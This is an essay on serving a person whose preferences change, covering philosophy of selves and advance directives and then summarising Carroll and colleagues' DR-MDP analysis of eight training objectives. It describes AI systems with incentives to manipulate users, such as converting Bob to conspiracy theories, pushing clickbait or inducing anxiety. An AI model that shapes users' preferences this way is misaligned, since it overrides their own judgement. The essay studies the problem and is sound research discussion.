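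Philosophers were debating such choices long before AI assistants existed. Many speak of a person's *selves*, meaning the person at different times, with the values she holds at each time. The term doesn't have to mean that Alice is literally several people, although some of the arguments depend on taking that idea quite seriously.

### The present self decides

The simplest answer is to do what Alice asks now. She is an adult, she will eat the food, and nobody else is obviously entitled to overrule her. The philosopher Richard Brandt thought it would be strange for people to base decisions partly on what they wanted ten years ago. Richard Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, gives another reason to distrust old plans. On the theory of *resolute choice*, a person picks the plan that looks best now and then follows it exactly. Someone who planned her whole life at 20 could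 then never rationally act on a preference she formed at 40.

Acting only on current preferences can go wrong when someone is tempted. In one of Pettigrew's examples, someone at 1pm would most like to spend five minutes on social media, would next prefer to stay off it, and least wants to spend half an hour there. Once she has logged on, half an hour becomes her favourite option. By 1:31 her original ranking is back. If she always acts on her current preferences, she spends half an hour there, which is the outcome she ranked last both before she started and afterwards.

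A defender of the present self can reply that the preference at 1:05 was never really hers. Pettigrew's earlier book manuscript, *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2018), develops this reply with two deathbed cases. Bill, a lifelong atheist, has valued facing death without religion, but now he is terrified and wants a priest. Pettigrew thinks Bill's values haven't changed and fear is keeping him from acting on them, whereas economists would often say his preferences have briefly changed. Pettigrew's view would explain why temptation feels like a conflict, since someone whose preferences had switched wouldn't feel pulled the other way. Brenda, also an atheist, converts after being overwhelmed by Michelangelo's *Pietà* at the Vatican. When she has a car accident on the way home and asks for a priest, most people would see nothing wrong with fetching one.

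The present-self view is more plausible with this amendment, but it is also harder to apply. Whoever serves Alice must now act on what she currently values, which may differ from what she currently requests. Her request alone may not reveal the difference, since Bill and Brenda make the same request. The amendment is also dangerous because a helper who would rather not follow someone's instructions can claim that they don't reflect who the person really is.

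### An earlier commitment can bind

Derek Parfit's 1984 example of a young Russian is the best-known case on the other side. In Pettigrew's retelling, Pyotr is a nineteenth-century count and a socialist who will one day inherit vast estates. He signs a document that will give the land to the peasants who farm it. Only his wife, Anna, can cancel the document, and he makes her promise not to, even if he asks. Years later his father dies, and Pyotr, now thoroughly bourgeois, asks Anna to cancel it.

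Parfit thought that Anna should refuse. This is puzzling because the person who received a promise can normally release the other from it. He reasoned that the older Pyotr is, in an ethically important sense, not the man to whom she made the promise. The young Pyotr had himself told his wife to regard him as gone if he ever lost his socialist ideals, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*.

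Alice's first instruction is a *self-binding request*, which asks a helper to refuse the person's own later requests. The best argument for honouring it is that it would otherwise be useless. Alice was the present self when she made it, and she wanted help against a later self whom she expected to weaken. An assistant that drops the rule as soon as she objects never gives her that help. Pettigrew's social media user could install an app that logs her off after five minutes. If the app is cheap, she gets nearly the outcome she likes best, so it is rational for her to install it.

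Parfit's explanation has an awkward consequence, though, because if the older Pyotr is a different man, the young one gave away an inheritance that was going to someone else. Much of the appeal of Anna's refusal may also come from its benefit to the peasants. If young Pyotr had been a reactionary and had made her promise to keep the land from them even if he became a socialist, few people would want her to keep that promise, although it would still come before the change of mind. The original story is therefore weaker evidence that earlier selves have authority over later ones than it first appears.

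No peasants depend on Alice's diet, so her request is closer to the app. But even the app raises a problem about autonomy. Many theorists hold that taking away someone's options reduces her autonomy, especially when she would have chosen one of them. Pettigrew points out that binding a later self reduces that self's autonomy if autonomy belongs to each self separately, but may be part of how a person runs her own life if it belongs to the whole person. He leaves open which view is right. A commitment seems to have more force when its maker foresaw the change that later came, as Alice foresaw her cravings, and less when something happens that she had not considered, such as a doctor telling her that she has recovered.

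### A later, better informed self has authority

Giving authority to later selves is attractive because they have usually seen more, and they know how the choice turned out. When Maren read the small print of her savings plan, nobody would have told her to keep following the preferences she had before she read it. People often reason this way. Someone who can't decide between a run and a film may choose the run because she knows she will be glad she did.

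Pettigrew shows how the same reasoning can go badly wrong. Deborah wants a child but has a virus. If she conceives now, the child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around 40, a risk she can avoid by waiting three months. But if she conceives now, she will come to love that particular child and prefer having had them to having had any other. She can correctly predict that she'll be glad she didn't wait, but this is a terrible reason to conceive now.

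Pettigrew objects that the reasoning ignores what Deborah values now and makes the wrong comparison. Suppose a reader becomes so absorbed in any book that she is always glad she chose it over the alternative. A bleak book would leave her miserable, and a light one would leave her cheerful. She would be glad of either choice, so her gladness does not help her choose. She should compare how good the bleak book would seem to her when miserable with how good the light one would seem to her when cheerful.

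Later approval can also come from pressure. In another of Pettigrew's examples, a government uses subliminal messages and emotional blackmail to push a man into adopting a child. He grows to love the child so much that when he learns what the government did, he is glad it did. Carroll and colleagues describe a similar version of Alice's story. Her assistant, trained to maximise her future satisfaction, learns that soothing her worries about her health works better than continually encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up truly satisfied, but her initial self would have been horrified. Her final satisfaction clearly cannot settle whether the assistant's influence was acceptable.

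So the authority of a later self depends on what she has learned since, and she may have learned nothing. When Alice is hungry at eleven at night after a bad day, she knows no more about her health than she did when she made the rule.

### All selves count, with weights

Pettigrew's own proposal gives every self a say. He treats a person rather like a committee whose members are her past, present and future selves, with the present self deciding on the committee's behalf. To evaluate an option $a$, she calculates

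$$V(a) = \sum_{s} P^{a}(s) \sum_{i} \alpha_{s,i}\, U^{a}_{s,i}$$

Here $s$ is a way her life might go, and $P^{a}(s)$ is how likely she now thinks it is if she chooses $a$. $U^{a}_{s,i}$ is the score her self at time $i$ in that life gives to how things turn out, and $\alpha_{s,i}$ is that self's weight. The weights within each life add up to one. The sum uses only her present self's beliefs, because these should already reflect whatever she knows about her past and future beliefs. Her current values do not reflect her past and future values in this way, so the values of her different selves need averaging.

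Suppose Maren is deciding whether to move from the city to a village, and assume for now that she is certain how each choice would turn out.

| | Past self | Present self | Future self | Total with weights 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 | Total with weights 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move | 2 | 6 | 9 | 6.1 | 3.9 |
| Stay | 8 | 5 | 3 | 5.0 | 6.6 |

Maren should move under the first set of weights and stay under the second, even though the scores are the same, so whoever chose the weights in effect decided where she lives.

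In Pettigrew's view, the present self decides how much weight to give the preferences of her past and future selves, and there are almost no rational requirements on how she does it. The considerations he offers are all about how closely she is connected to another self. She may share memories, beliefs or values with that self, or she may owe it something. To support giving weight to the past, he describes Roshni, whose late grandmother gave up a great deal for her education and hoped she would go to university. Roshni may reasonably let that hope tip the balance. In the same way, a person may owe something to an earlier self whose sacrifices she now benefits from. For the same reason, Pettigrew rejects Brandt's view that past values should never count.

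Fernando can sign a binding agreement to give a tenth of his pension to charity, but he knows that by retirement he will want his children to have the money. If his future preferences are weighted by how far he will still share his present values, then the more strongly the older Fernando objects, the less weight he gets. Pettigrew counts this in the method's favour, because otherwise a sufficiently extreme future self would always win. But it also lets the present self reduce the weight of any self who disagrees, until only the present self's preferences count. If an assistant did the calculation, its developer might also fix the weights for millions of people who had never thought about them.

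The table also assumes that Maren's future self will be the same whether she moves or stays. But if she stays, she might put down roots and come to rate staying at 8. With the first set of weights, staying would then total 6.5 and beat moving. Under Pettigrew's rule, the selves who would exist if she took an option judge that option, and she uses probabilities when she isn't sure who they would be. If Maren thinks there is a 40% chance that she would put down roots, staying is worth $0.6 \times 5.0 + 0.4 \times 6.5 = 5.6$, so she should still move. Staying would come out ahead only if that probability exceeded about 73%.

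All of this assumes that a 9 from one self means the same as a 9 from another. Suppose village life makes people score more generously, so that the future villager's 9 is worth only a 5 on the other selves' scale. Moving then totals 4.9, a tenth of a point less than staying. Pettigrew rejects the obvious fix of setting everyone's worst outcome at 0 and best at 1, because a man could then raise the value of his lemon ice cream just by imagining a worse form of torture. He suggests comparing intervals instead. Maren might judge that her opinion of living in the village has risen by as much as the gap she used to see between a flat with a garden and one without. Two such matches are enough to put both selves on one scale. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, research on how people with disabilities judge their own welfare suggests that these comparisons are difficult to make.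 The encyclopedia also reports the philosopher L. A. Paul's objection that the method treats a person's future selves as if they were other people.

Another weakness, which Pettigrew himself works through, is that the verdict can depend on how finely one describes the options. In his example, a man who may adopt a girl called Sophie will come to value whatever temperament he believes she has, and to dislike the opposite one. If he describes the outcome as "becoming Sophie's parent", adopting scores 2 and not adopting scores 1. If he splits it into "Sophie is an introvert" and "Sophie is an extrovert", adopting scores 0, though nothing about Sophie or the man has changed. Pettigrew's answer is to describe outcomes in enough detail to include everything that any of the selves cares about. That rule is sensible for a philosopher but hard for an assistant to follow, because its user model holds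 a few hundred lines about Maren at best.

### When the choice changes the chooser

Pettigrew's method needs an estimate of what a future self would value, but Paul argues that people cannot get one for some of the most important choices. An experience is *epistemically transformative* if a person can't know what it is like without having it, and *personally transformative* if it changes who they are, for example by replacing their core preferences. Paul's main example, in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* (2015), is having a first child.

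Her argument starts from the way people are supposed to make this decision, which is to imagine what having a child would be like for them, compare it with not having one, and choose the better. To do this rationally, they need at least a rough value for each outcome. But a prospective parent is like Mary, the scientist in a thought experiment who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room and can't know what seeing red is like until she leaves. Prospective parents can't know what having a child will be like for them, so they have no rational basis for valuing it, and a choice made this way is not rational, whichever option they pick. Cautious rules, such as choosing the option with the least bad worst case, don't help because they also need values for the outcomes.

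The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy collects many of the replies. Some critics deny that parenthood is so mysterious. Elizabeth Harman argues that helping to raise a much younger sibling, or watching a close friend become a parent, provides at least some evidence of what it is like. Others accept that parenthood is mysterious but deny that this matters. Tom Dougherty, Sophie Horowitz and Paulina Sliwa imagine a box that everyone enjoys looking into, although nobody can describe the experience. It is surely rational to look. Pettigrew similarly treats the unknown value as another uncertainty, to which a person can assign probabilities using evidence about how others have changed. The blog post *My thoughts on L. A. Paul's "Transformative Experience"* (2025) repeats the view its author reached in 2013, that people can make the decision rationally.

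Paul answers that people who rely on such evidence are no longer choosing based on what the experience will be like for them, and so are not choosing authentically. The first claim seems right, but the second seems less convincing, because someone who asks ten parents for advice does not obviously make a less authentic decision than someone who consults only her own imagination. Sarah Moss's objection should worry the designers of assistants more. Suppose half of all mothers describe childbirth as miraculous, but only a tenth of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who can't rule out that she will decline an epidural doesn't know that her own chance is one half. An assistant with data on a million users faces the same difficulty with each of them.

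Edna Ullmann-Margalit had reached a similar conclusion by a different argument. In *Big Decisions* (2006) she compares decision theory to Newtonian physics, which works for middle-sized objects but fails for very small and very large ones. In an example of a small decision from Oxford University Press (2021), a shopper faces a shelf of identical boxes of corn flakes. She just picks one, and would be foolish to deliberate. Big decisions, such as marriage and emigration, change a person's core beliefs and desires, and she can't undo them. The old self and the new one judge by different standards, so neither can judge the decision neutrally. Ullmann-Margalit's practical advice is to be reasonable where one can't be rational, by making the change smaller and easier to reverse. A couple might live together before they marry, for example. This is good advice for an assistant too, since it doesn't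 require anyone to work out which self is right. But small steps can also lead a person into a life she would never have agreed to all at once, and Ullmann-Margalit distinguished knowingly opting for a new life from drifting into one.

Paul and Ullmann-Margalit both picture a gap between an old self and a new one. Agnes Callard's 2018 account of *aspiration* is about people who are partway through such a change. Someone who wants to appreciate wine can't yet say what is good about it, because that is part of what she is trying to learn. Callard argues that a dim idea of the value she is aiming at is enough for her to act rationally, and calls such provisional reasons *proleptic*. On this account, even parenthood looks less like a leap, since people often spend years thinking and learning about it first. Ruth Chang's *Transformative Choices* adds that sometimes the choice itself changes a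 person, rather than an experience that follows from it. When her other reasons don't settle the matter, she commits herself to one option and so becomes someone for whom it is the right one.

Callard's account suggests that asking "which self?" can leave out the most important fact about a person, which is how she is trying to change. An aspiring wine lover who prefers lemonade tonight has not given up on wine. Her current preference is real, but she wants to outgrow it. The account is less useful for people who change without trying to, such as Maren, whose diagnosis changed her.

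### Advance directives in dementia

Doctors and families already face a hard form of this problem when they decide whether to follow an *advance directive*, a document in which a competent adult says how others should treat her if she later can't decide for herself. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin discussed a real patient known as Margo, who had Alzheimer's disease and was by all appearances very happy. She painted the same picture over and over and enjoyed mystery novels, though she seemed to jump about in them at random. Dworkin asked what her doctors should do if she had signed a directive years earlier that refused treatment for any other life-threatening illness. She might, for example, catch pneumonia, which antibiotics would probably cure.

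Dworkin thought they should follow the directive. He distinguished *experiential interests*, such as pleasure and comfort, from *critical interests*, which concern what the person believes makes their life good. He argued that people have a right to autonomy because they can shape their lives according to their convictions. Margo has lost that ability, so her present wishes are not an exercise of autonomy, and the directive is the last decision that was. He called this *precedent autonomy*. He also argued that following the directive would be better for Margo. She still has her critical interests even though she has forgotten them, and by her own earlier standards a long decline would spoil the life she had made.

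Rebecca Dresser, a professor of law and medical ethics, replied to Dworkin in 1995. She argued that people who sign directives often know little about what dementia is like, and by the time they can find out, they can no longer revise the document. Many people also don't live by the kind of overall life plan Dworkin had in mind. And if Parfit is right about identity, the person who signed the form may have no special authority over the patient. Dresser concluded that doctors and courts should give priority to the current interests of Margo, who enjoys her life.

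The dispute depends largely on whether Margo can still value things. Agnieszka Jaworska argued in 1999 that many people with Alzheimer's disease can. They may be unable to plan or to see their lives as a whole, yet they still think some things are worth doing and feel ashamed when they fail at them. If so, Dworkin's argument applies only to patients in the later stages, and an earlier patient's wishes deserve more respect than he gave them. Dresser's strongest point holds either way. Following the directive means letting a contented person die for the sake of convictions she no longer has, and that requires more confidence in the earlier self's foresight than most directives can justify. The drawback of her view is that nobody can securely plan for their own dementia, which many people want to do.

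Dworkin's argument gives only limited support to self-binding requests. He accepted that a competent person's new decision replaces her old one, and that precedent autonomy applies only once she can no longer make such decisions. A craving for chips does not make Alice incompetent, so Dworkin and Dresser would probably both let her have them.

### What Alice's assistant should do

The answer depends on details the original case leaves out. In one version, Alice asks for a burger three weeks after making the rule, late at night after a miserable day. In another, she asks a year later, over breakfast. Her doctor is happy with her test results, and she says the rule has taken all the pleasure out of eating.

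Pettigrew's method needs a weight for each of a person's selves and a score from each self for each option. Suppose the selves are the Alice who made the rule, the Alice who is asking and the Alice of next month, with weights of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. In the late-night version, they score ordering at 1, 9 and 3, and refusing at 9, 2 and 7. Refusing has the higher weighted total, 5.6 to 4.8. In the version a year later, they score ordering at 1, 8 and 7, and refusing at 9, 3 and 4. Ordering then has the higher total, 5.6 to 5.1.

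| Position | Late at night, after three weeks | At breakfast, after a year |
|---|---|---|
| The present self decides | Order the burger, unless the request conflicts with what she still values | Order it |
| An earlier commitment can bind | Refuse, since this is the situation she made the rule for | Refuse if she meant the rule to be permanent; order if she meant it to last until she was well |
| A better informed later self has authority | Refuse, since she has learned nothing new | Order it, since she now knows her results and what the rule is like to live with |
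| All selves count, with weights | Refuse, on these scores and weights | Order it, on these scores and weights |
| Keep big changes reversible (Ullmann-Margalit) | One meal is not a big decision; allow it or not, but keep the rule | Suspend the rule for a month before deleting it |
| Support what she aspires to (Callard) | Remind her of her aim, and don't treat a lapse as giving up | Ask whether she still has the aim, and drop the rule if she doesn't |

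The positions differ mostly on the late-night request, where the stakes are lower than in the philosophers' examples. Only Anna could cancel Pyotr's document, but Alice can order the burger herself. A refusal from her assistant therefore takes little away from her, but also protects her less. A refusal would matter more if the assistant controlled her money or her front door.

The assistant could have avoided much of the remaining conflict by asking her, on the day she made the rule, how it should end. She might have told it to refuse at first but give way if she asked again the next morning, or to drop the rule once her doctor was satisfied. Most cravings would pass overnight, and a woman who had really changed her mind would miss only one burger. The delay would not have helped Pyotr, whose new opinions would have been just as firm the next day.

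## Can one objective cover changing preferences?

Alice's assistant can ask her how her diet rule should end. A developer who trains an assistant for many people faces the problem earlier, because training needs an objective, a quantity to maximize. If the objective refers to what the user wants, the developer has to specify which wants count as they change over time, before anyone knows how the user will change. In 2024, Carroll and colleagues examined eight ways of doing this and concluded that each one either rewards an AI system for influencing people in ways they may not want or is so cautious that the best choice under it is often to do nothing.

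### The parts of a DR-MDP

The usual model of sequential decisions is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how likely each action is to lead to each next state, and one reward function that scores every step. A DR-MDP replaces that single function with one for each state of mind the person can be in. It has five components, $\langle S, \Theta, A, T, R_\theta \rangle$:

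- $S$ is the set of states the outside world can be in.
- $\Theta$ is the set of *cognitive states* the person can be in. A cognitive state $\theta$ includes everything that affects how they evaluate events, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions.
- $A$ is the set of actions open to the AI, normally including doing nothing.
- $T(s', \theta' \mid s, \theta, a)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads to world state $s'$ and cognitive state $\theta'$. The AI's influence on the person enters the model here.
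- $R_\theta(s, a, s')$ is the score that the person, when in cognitive state $\theta$, gives to a step from $s$ to $s'$ by action $a$.

A person in one state of mind can therefore score steps that happen while they are in another. At 31, Maren can judge what her assistant should do if she ever loses her faith, and at 36 she can judge the donations it sent five years earlier. The model includes a score from each state of mind for the same step but has no rule for choosing between the scores.

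Carroll and colleagues informally define a person's reward function as whatever the best available learning method would infer from them at that moment. The inferred function therefore reflects hunger, mood and mistakes as well as preferences. They think these influences generally shouldn't count as changes in reward, but doubt that anyone can fully separate them from preferences.

A policy is optimal with respect to $\theta$ if it maximises the expected total of $R_\theta$ over $H$ steps, where $H$ is the *horizon*. A DR-MDP is *normatively ambiguous* when no single policy is optimal for every cognitive state the person could reach. Someone then has to choose a utility function $U(\xi)$, which gives one score to a whole course of events $\xi$, and that choice determines whose evaluations count. Carroll and colleagues prove that for any $U$, an ordinary MDP whose states include the full history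 has the same optimal policies. In this formal sense, one objective can always cover changing preferences. It is still an open question whether any single choice of $U$ gives acceptable results across the situations an assistant will meet.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the paper's main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Whichever state Bob starts in, he ends up a conspiracy theorist if the system shows him the theories and in his natural state if it does nothing.

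| Who is scoring | Do nothing | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Converted Bob | −100 | 100 |

Natural Bob wants the system never to show him this material, even if he became a believer. Converted Bob always wants to see it, even if he stopped believing. No policy is optimal for both, so the case is normatively ambiguous.

An obvious objective is the sum of Bob's ratings of each step at the time, which Carroll and colleagues call *real-time reward*. Bob starts in his natural state, so his first exposure scores −100, but it also converts him, and every later exposure scores 100. Over $H$ steps, constant exposure totals $-100 + 100(H-1) = 100H - 200$, and doing nothing totals $10H$. Over two steps, doing nothing scores higher (20 against 0), so the system leaves Bob alone. Over three or more, constant exposure scores higher (100 against 30 at three steps,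 800 against 100 at ten), so the system converts him.

A stronger objection from natural Bob would only lengthen the horizon needed for converting him to score higher. If the first exposure scored −1,000, conversion would still score higher over 13 or more steps. Carroll and colleagues consider letting his objection grow with the horizon, so that conversion never scores higher. But converted Bob could then raise his own scores in response, and each would keep strengthening his scores to outweigh the other's, without end.

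Real-time reward can favour influencing a person who prefers inaction both before and after the influence. In a second example from Carroll and colleagues, a person initially gives 5 to inaction and 0 to influence. Influence brings about another cognitive state, in which the same person gives 25 to inaction and 20 to influence. Over ten steps, constant inaction earns 50, while influencing the person until the last step earns 185, because the influenced person gives both options higher marks. Carroll and colleagues think the system should respect the preference shared by both states. A defender of real-time reward could reply that living at 20 is better than living at 5, just as they might say the system did Bob a favour if converted Bob really is so much happier. That reply works only if the marks measure wellbeing on a common scale, the same assumption that caused trouble when Maren's future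 villager became a more generous scorer.

### Serving the initial self

Learning what Bob wants at the start and holding the system to that might seem safer. If the objective ignores all later changes in Bob, the system would appear to gain nothing by causing them.

This works if Bob is in his natural state when the developer collects his preferences. If he is already a conspiracy theorist, the optimal policy is to show him conspiracy theories indefinitely. If he then returns to his natural state by chance and objects, the optimal policy is to convert him again, because only his initial scores count. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*, their counterpart of value lock-in. Retraining would help only if the developer happened to ask Bob for his preferences while he was in his natural state, since converted Bob would ask for more conspiracy theories.

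They also consider a cooking game in which a player starts out caring only about delivering finished soups but comes to enjoy whichever job they do. A robot that serves the player's initial preferences would stop them from ever picking up an onion, even when that would raise the score, because they might come to like the job. This would prevent the kind of experience through which people find out what they enjoy. Each soup needs three onions but only one plate, so a robot maximising real-time reward would instead block the plates until the player took up onions and began to enjoy them.

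Scoring by the initial reward function can also push people away from the preferences it represents. In an example Carroll and colleagues adapt from Parfit, Derek's one great ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He never pursues it on his own, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. Once he lives as a poet, he hates it and loses the ambition. His initial reward function rates the poet's life highly, so the optimal policy is to push him into it and keep him there, even though his later reward function scores each step at −10. Carroll and colleagues add that one can easily construct cases in which the later scores are arbitrarily low.

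Another example is a man who drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two. He always drinks one unit less than he aims for. An AI system can get him to two by making him so anxious about dehydration that he aims for three. This improves his score from −1 to 0 by his initial standards, but the result scores −5 by his new standards because he now worries about water and still misses his target.

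### The eight objectives

In the table below, $R_\theta(t)$ is the score that a person in cognitive state $\theta$ gives to step $t$, and $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the policy of always doing nothing. The system maximises the expected value of each quantity.

| Objective | Quantity | Motive | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | $\sum_t R_{\theta_t}(t)$ | The person living through a moment should judge it | Pays to change people into higher scorers |
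| Final reward | $\sum_t R_{\theta_H}(t)$ | People judge best in hindsight | Ignores everyone but the last self, whom the system can shape |
| Initial reward | $\sum_t R_{\theta_0}(t)$ | Ignoring later changes should remove the reason to cause them | Lock-in, and cases like Derek's |
| Natural shifts reward | $\sum_t \sum_\theta P(\theta_t = \theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})\, R_\theta(t)$ | People would have changed anyway, so follow that path | No credit for helping people develop beyond it; still pushes Derek |
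| Constrained real-time reward | $\sum_t R_{\theta_t}(t)$, with the person's reward function developing exactly as under $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ | Forbid influence, then please the person | Often leaves only inaction |
| Myopic reward | $R_{\theta_t}(t)$, one step at a time | A system that ignores the future won't try to shape it | Some influence pays at once; weaker performance |
| Privileged reward | $\sum_t R_{\theta^*}(t)$ | One state of mind $\theta^*$ is the right judge | Someone must pick $\theta^*$; still pushes Derek if it is his ambition |
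| ParetoUD | Any efficient policy that every reachable self rates at least as highly as $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ | Act only where all the selves agree | Often leaves only inaction |

The final reward objective constrains the system least. Even with a horizon of one step, converting Bob scores 100, because the score uses his preferences after conversion, while leaving him alone scores 10. The score leaves out the −100 that natural Bob assigns to being converted.

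The natural shifts objective weights each state of mind by its probability of occurring if the AI did nothing. It would let a user outgrow their initial preferences, but only in the ways they would have without the AI. The constrained version is much stricter. If beliefs count as part of the cognitive state, an assistant that told Maren about the fee on her savings plan would break the constraint unless she would have found out at the same time without the assistant.

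A privileged reward function could be an idealised one, such as one based on Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition", meaning what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. Carroll and colleagues have no objection if a developer picks the right reward function, but the original problem was how to pick it.

Their optimal policies for four small cases show the pattern more clearly than the objections do. In the remaining case, a recommender can offer news, which is the default, or clickbait. Clickbait pleases the user more at first but leaves them disillusioned with the recommendations.

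| Objective | Bob, starting natural | Derek | Clickbait | Water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Convert | Leave alone | News, then clickbait at the last step | Leave alone |
| Final | Convert | Push until the last step | News | Leave alone |
| Initial | Leave alone | Push | Clickbait | Aim for three |
| Natural shifts | Leave alone | Push | Clickbait | Aim for three |
| Constrained real-time | Leave alone | Leave alone | News | Leave alone |
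| Myopic | Leave alone | Push | Clickbait until disillusioned | Aim for four |
| Privileged | Depends on $\theta^*$ | Depends on $\theta^*$ | Depends on $\theta^*$ | Depends on $\theta^*$ |
| ParetoUD | Leave alone | Leave alone | News | Aim for three |

Constrained real-time reward has the fewest problems in the table, but it always picks the default, so it does no better than a system that is switched off.

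Carroll and colleagues also match the objectives to existing training methods. Recommenders that use reinforcement learning count clicks as they happen, which is close to real-time reward. Learning a reward model first and optimising it afterwards can amount to initial reward. RLHF for language models resembles final reward if each word fragment counts as a step, because a rater judges the answer after reading all of it. If each turn of the conversation is a step, it resembles myopic reward. These matches are loose, and they depend on the assumptions that the system can infer the person's cognitive state and that people in the same state change in the same ways. If those assumptions fail, Carroll and colleagues expect training to produce an arbitrary mixture of many people's states of mind, which would be a privileged reward that nobody chose.

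### How far ahead the system plans

Carroll and colleagues say that a policy influences a person if it changes the probability distribution over how their reward function develops, relative to inaction ($\pi_{\text{noop}}$). An objective creates an *incentive for influence* if every optimal policy influences the person. Side effects count as influence, so the system need not intend it.

Earlier researchers disagreed about whether planning further ahead makes such incentives better or worse. Carroll and colleagues explain the disagreement by separating three effects of a longer planning horizon.

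1. **More kinds of influence become possible.** If it takes 20 steps to change someone's mind, a system that trains on ten-step episodes cannot learn to do it.
2. **Influence has time to pay off.** Converting Bob costs 100 points at first and becomes worthwhile only at the third step.
3. **Delayed costs become visible.** Clickbait wins if only the next click counts and loses once the user's disillusionment enters the sum. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

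Their Theorem 1 concerns the second effect. It covers finite cases with two cognitive states, no randomness, and a change that nobody can undo. Suppose that after the change some policy gets more reward per step, in the long run, than any policy that never causes the change. Then for a long enough horizon, every policy that maximises real-time reward causes it. This is because causing the change loses a fixed amount of reward, which approaches zero per step as the horizon grows, while the gain keeps accumulating. Bob's case doesn't meet the exact conditions because he can recover, but the same arithmetic explains it. The theorem applies whether the change is good or bad, so it also covers a tutor who brings a bored pupil to love mathematics.

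Influence can also score higher than inaction at medium horizons but lower at short and long ones. In one of their constructed cases, inaction earns 1 point a step, while influence loses 10 points in each of the first two steps and then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on, eventually falling below zero. Influence earns more in total for horizons of 6 to 15 steps and less for all others. In another case, the higher-scoring choice changes with every added step. A developer who shortens or lengthens the horizon to remove one kind of influence may therefore introduce another.

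It can even be hard to tell how far ahead a system is planning. In 2016 YouTube chose each video by its predicted effect on watch time for the whole session. The system planned only one step ahead, but its predictions already included what the viewer and the recommender would do next. Carroll and colleagues argue that if the predictions are accurate and the developer keeps retraining on new data, such a system approaches the policy that full long-term planning would produce.

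A later theorem seems to favour short horizons. *MONA* (2025) describes a method that optimises each step separately, with an overseer's approval reflecting the step's longer-term value. The theorem shows that an agent trained this way has no incentive to control states or rewards beyond the current step, whereas an ordinary reinforcement learning agent has an incentive to control all of them. This doesn't contradict the clickbait example, in which a myopic recommender disillusions users without gaining anything from it, because *MONA* counts an incentive only where controlling a later state is a means to reward.

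### Acting only where every self agrees

The last objective, ParetoUD, is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. Let $EU_\theta(\pi)$ be the expected total that a person in cognitive state $\theta$ gives to policy $\pi$. The policy is *unambiguously desirable* if

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \geq EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for every } \theta \in \Theta.$$

ParetoUD then selects a Pareto-efficient policy from those that pass, meaning that no other passing policy is better for some selves without being worse for others. This allows influence that all the selves welcome, without comparing one self's points with another's. It extends Pettigrew's proposed rule for nudges, which requires people to approve of a nudge both before and after it.

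Inaction always passes the test, because substituting $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ for $\pi$ makes the two sides equal. It may be the only policy that passes, since a policy fails if even one self prefers inaction to it. In Bob's case, each exposure lowers natural Bob's score by 110 points compared with leaving him alone, so any policy that includes even one exposure fails, however much converted Bob would gain.

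The ParetoUD criterion can still recommend action. For example, Taylor can't decide between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher, and an AI system could persuade Taylor to choose either. The undecided Taylor, the future cook and the future teacher all agree that staying undecided is worst, so ParetoUD permits the system to persuade Taylor either way. But it gives no guidance on which career to favor, which is what Taylor most needs to know.

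The water case is more troubling because ParetoUD recommends making the man anxious. All his possible selves would rather he drank two units than one. The worry doesn't count against the policy, probably because the penalty for it depends only on which self is scoring, so it is the same on both sides of each comparison and cancels out. Optimizing real-time reward, which converts Bob, leaves this man alone because that objective counts how he feels after the change. Carroll and colleagues say ParetoUD's answer here is hard to assess.

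The criterion is also cautious in these examples partly because the systems do so little. The test compares totals over everything a system does, so help in one area can offset harm in another. Suppose Bob's assistant also does his paperwork, which both Bobs value at 120 points a step. An assistant that does the paperwork and shows conspiracy theories now gets 20 points a step from natural Bob, more than the 10 he gives to inaction, and 220 from converted Bob, so it passes. It is also Pareto efficient, because converted Bob would be worse off with any less exposure. ParetoUD would equally permit an assistant that did the paperwork and left Bob's beliefs alone, but it doesn't require this. A developer could prevent such offsetting by testing each kind of action separately, which would lead to more vetoes.

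### What the examples can support

Carroll and colleagues describe their cases as proofs that failures exist. The cases are enough to refute a claim that any of the eight objectives is safe in every situation. They don't show how often the failures would occur in a deployed assistant, or that a different objective would also fail.

They give one argument against every possible objective. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise, which she dislikes now but will be glad of once she has energy. Her scores are the same as Bob's, with "tired" in place of "natural" and "energised" in place of "converted". If nudging Diana is right and converting Bob is wrong, no rule that uses only these scores can get both cases right.

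The argument is valid, but its premise is weaker than it looks. Carroll and colleagues themselves rate leaving Diana alone as roughly acceptable and nudging her as hard to judge, so it is not clear that the two cases call for opposite answers. A richer model could also distinguish the cases, for example by recording whether the system deceived the person or whether she had asked for nudges when she signed up. Carroll and colleagues reply that modellers can't include everything relevant, which is plausible for an open-ended assistant. They also acknowledge that a DR-MDP cannot directly express how people feel about being changed, and suggest letting reward functions score the move from one reward function to another.

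The conclusion also depends heavily on the "do nothing" baseline. For recommenders, researchers have used a reverse chronological feed, random recommendations, a rival algorithm and no platform as baselines. In the clickbait case, Carroll and colleagues chose news as the default and called the choice somewhat arbitrary. The choice matters because the unambiguous desirability test protects whatever the baseline is. Suppose Bob already uses a service that shows him conspiracy theories, and the developer treats that service as the baseline. Converted Bob now loses 200 points each time a new system withholds them, so he vetoes every improvement, and the only policy that passes is to keep showing them. For an assistant that has booked Maren's travel for five years, the baseline could be silence, last year's version of the assistant, or whatever she would have used instead.

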